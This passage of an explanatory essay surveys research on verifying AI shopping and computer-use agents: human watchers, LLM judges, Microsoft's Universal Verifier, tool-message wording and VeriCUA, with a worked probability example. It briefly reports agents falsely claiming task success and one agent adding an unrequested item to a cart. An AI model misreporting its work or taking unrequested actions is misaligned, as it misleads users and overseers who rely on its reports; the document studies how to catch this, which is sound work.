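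Watching the agent can help people catch plainly visible errors. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people used mock websites with manipulative designs, either alone or while watching recordings of OpenAI's Operator. When a site slipped an extra item into the cart, 70% of those working alone dealt with it, as did everyone watching the agent. For preselected settings, the figures were 33% and 80%. But the watchers often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, and several looked only at the item it had chosen. When the site buried the relevant information, only a third of the watchers avoided the problem.

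### When the record doesn't settle the matter

Even a reader who makes no mistakes can't always tell from the record whether a purchase was right. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters when AI models judge the records. They gave the judges records from saved runs of two agents, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the same 300 tasks. Both agents are from early 2025, but their age matters less here because the experiment tests the judges.

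Each judge received the task, the agent's actions and reasoning, the web addresses, any error messages and the final screenshot. Under one rule, it had to decide whether the run had probably succeeded. Under the other, it had to decide whether the record supported success. Nothing else changed. With a judge called Astra, the results were:

| Rule | Qwen | Claude | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
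| The run probably succeeded | 18.33% | 26.67% | 8.33 points |
| The record supports success | 13.17% | 14.50% | 1.33 points |

Claude still came first, but most of its lead disappeared. The stricter rule allows only two answers, so a "no" can mean either that the agent failed or that the record is unclear. When Wang and colleagues let Astra mark runs as unresolved, it did so for 12.7% of Qwen's runs and 23.2% of Claude's. It found clear evidence of failure in 74.3% of Qwen's runs and 62.5% of Claude's. Much of Claude's apparent advantage therefore came from runs that looked fine but whose records were too unclear to confirm success.

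The effect was smaller in other comparisons. Adding earlier screenshots reduced the drop in Astra's figures to 3.67 points. With two other judges, Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, the lead fell by 1.17 to 3.33 points. In two of these comparisons, the uncertainty was large enough that the true change could have been zero.

#### The laptop order

One task was to order a "Development Laptop (PC)", and the confirmation named a Dell XPS 13. Astra could see that Qwen's agent had clicked "Order Now", and under the lenient rule it concluded that the agent had bought the wrong product. Under the same rule, it passed Claude's run on this task. Under the strict rule, it passed neither run.

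The two names referred to the same laptop, as a saved product page showed. Once the researchers added that connection to the record, Astra passed both runs under the lenient rule. It still passed neither under the strict rule, because the record didn't show which configuration each agent had selected. Evidence of the configuration alone wasn't enough either, because the judge couldn't tell whether the Dell was the right machine. Astra certified the two purchases only when the record established both the product's identity and its configuration.

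A person comparing the email with the request could easily make the same mistake and return the right laptop. Under Ana's checking procedure, an unfamiliar product name should count as unresolved until she looks it up. Saved material often contains relevant evidence. Wang and colleagues found some for 52 of the 59 runs that contributed to the change in Astra's original result. Some of it supported success and some counted against it.

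### A verifier that makes its own checklist

A program could do the comparison for Ana if it was careful enough. In April 2026, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, described Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which works rather like her procedure:

1. A model writes a list of separate criteria from the request alone, before it sees what the agent did. Criteria that apply only in some circumstances, such as "if organic blueberries are unavailable, buy ordinary ones", count only when those circumstances arise.
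2. The verifier scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, and keeps the most relevant few for each.
3. It grades the criteria once from the agent's written actions and again with the screenshots. If the agent's claims conflict with a screenshot, the screenshot wins.
4. It looks for side effects that nobody requested, such as an extra item in the cart.
5. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

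Writing the criteria before grading matters because early versions did both in one model call, which tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met. Matching screenshots to criteria saves the verifier from searching dozens of images at once for one decisive menu. The search for side effects covers mistakes that a list based on the request would miss. In one run, the user asked the agent only to compare delivery options for a car part, but the agent put the part in the cart.

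Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier's judgements with those of their own annotators on 140 runs and those of outside annotators on 106 runs. They also tested two older verifiers, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, both in their original form and with the newer model that the Universal Verifier used. The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that a verifier marks as successes.

| Verifier | False positive rate, 140 runs | False positive rate, 106 runs | Successes rejected, 140 runs | Successes rejected, 106 runs |
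|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, original | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge, original | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager, newer model | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge, newer model | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

The newer model accounts for a good part of the improvement, especially on the 140 runs, but not all of it. The 0.08 is a better guide than the 0.01 because the designers used the 140 runs to refine the verifier. The low false positive rates come with many false negatives, since the verifier rejected nearly a third of the successful runs in both sets.

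The outside annotators judged each run twice, before and after they saw the verifier's verdict and reasoning. They changed 34 of their judgements about the outcome (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure. Some annotators may have deferred to the verifier, but one gave specific examples of errors it had pointed out and concluded that "a workflow can look methodical and still fail on the final selection step". In one example, an agent searching for the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several requirements had set all the right filters, so the annotator trusted the result, although a cheaper car was visible on the page.

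### What clearer wording can fix

Whether a person or a program reads the confirmation, noticing an error depends on what the message contains. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) tested this with a research assistant for a historical archive. The archive held 4,772 documents dated 1920, but the search tool returned at most 20 and reported "Found 20 document(s)". An agent that read this could reasonably tell a user that there were only 20, and a verifier with the same text had no reason to object.

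Jeffries wrote 30 false answers of this kind, based on tool messages that left out a search limit, did not show that a list was incomplete, or presented an estimate as exact. Three verifiers judged each answer against the original message and against a clearer version, such as "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents". All three accepted all 30 false answers when given the original messages and rejected all 30 when given the clearer ones.

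Clearer wording helped little when identification numbers were easy to confuse. The archive numbered its documents and its page scans separately, so the same number could be valid for both. Labelling the numbers reduced the verifiers' false acceptances only from 18 in 30 to 14 in 30. Jeffries concludes that software should enforce the distinction between the two kinds of number. Software may also need to look up a shop's product codes or an airline's fare codes, instead of relying on a reader to interpret them.

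A verifier also needs the right question. Jeffries took 46 false answers that agents had actually written and had two verifiers judge each one under four conditions:

| Question | Answers accepted with the tool's message only | Answers accepted with the missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 88 of 92 | 56 of 92 |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 of 92 | 0 of 92 |

Ana's verifier would similarly need both her request and an instruction to compare the order with it. If it had only the email and checked whether the shop had confirmed a lotion order, it would approve the lavender lotion.

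Jeffries chose cases with known defects, so the 90 reversals don't show how often unclear wording causes errors. The clearer messages also sometimes included instructions for how the model should treat the new information. Still, a seller could easily apply the basic lesson. If TAP's receipt included "Non-refundable" beside the fare code, Ana wouldn't have to look up the code.

### Checking what the system saved

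A verifier can also inspect the stored result, not only the message. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that examines files, databases and settings after an agent finishes. The agent's report of success can suggest where to look but can never satisfy a requirement by itself. The verifier marks a requirement as met only if it finds evidence such as the saved file, and as unmet only if two separate checks agree. If the evidence doesn't show whether the task was completed, it can return no verdict.

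Sun and colleagues tested it on an Android phone, a desktop computer and scientific software. It reached a verdict on 70% to 82% of the tasks, and it rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports that a task was complete. Its false positive rate was 5.4% to 13.9%, compared with 15.4% to 27.9% for a model that judged the runs from what it was shown.

None of these tests involved a shop. For Ana's purchases, the nearest equivalent to a saved file is her order page. A verifier could open it through her account and would then have both the recorded order and the email. It could mark the fare as unresolved instead of guessing.

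### How much reading improves the odds

In the earlier made-up example, 73.75 of every 100 attempts led to a confirmation. Suppose Ana now reads every confirmation, catches two thirds of the wrong orders, and mistakenly flags 2% of the right ones. Also assume that she never spots the rare confirmation for an order that doesn't exist, because its text looks correct.

| Outcome | Attempts with a confirmation | Flagged | Passed |
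|---|---|---|---|
| Right order | 58.8 | 1.18 | 57.62 |
| Wrong order | 14.7 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| Missing order | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total | 73.75 | 10.98 | 62.77 |

P(right order | Ana passes it) = 57.62 / 62.77 ≈ 91.8%

Her confidence was 79.7% with the confirmation unread, so reading it removes more than half of the remaining doubt. About nine in ten of the errors she flags are real, so her flags are also worth acting on.

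The result depends heavily on what share of the errors she catches. With the same 2% of false flags, about 88% of unflagged orders would be right for a reader who caught half of the wrong orders. For one who caught 7%, like the voters, the figure would be 80.5%, which is hardly better than not reading. If Ana catches two thirds of the errors in the emails she reads but opens only half of them, about 85% of the orders she doesn't flag will be right.

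A verifier with the Universal Verifier's error rates on the 106 runs would do better by this measure, because about 97% of the orders it passed would be right. But it would flag about 18 right orders along with 13 or 14 wrong ones. If the agent automatically returned every flagged order, returning the right ones would be a nuisance. If Ana opened the order page for each flagged purchase instead, she would check about 32 of the nearly 74 orders, and could check them more carefully than she would if she had to check them all.
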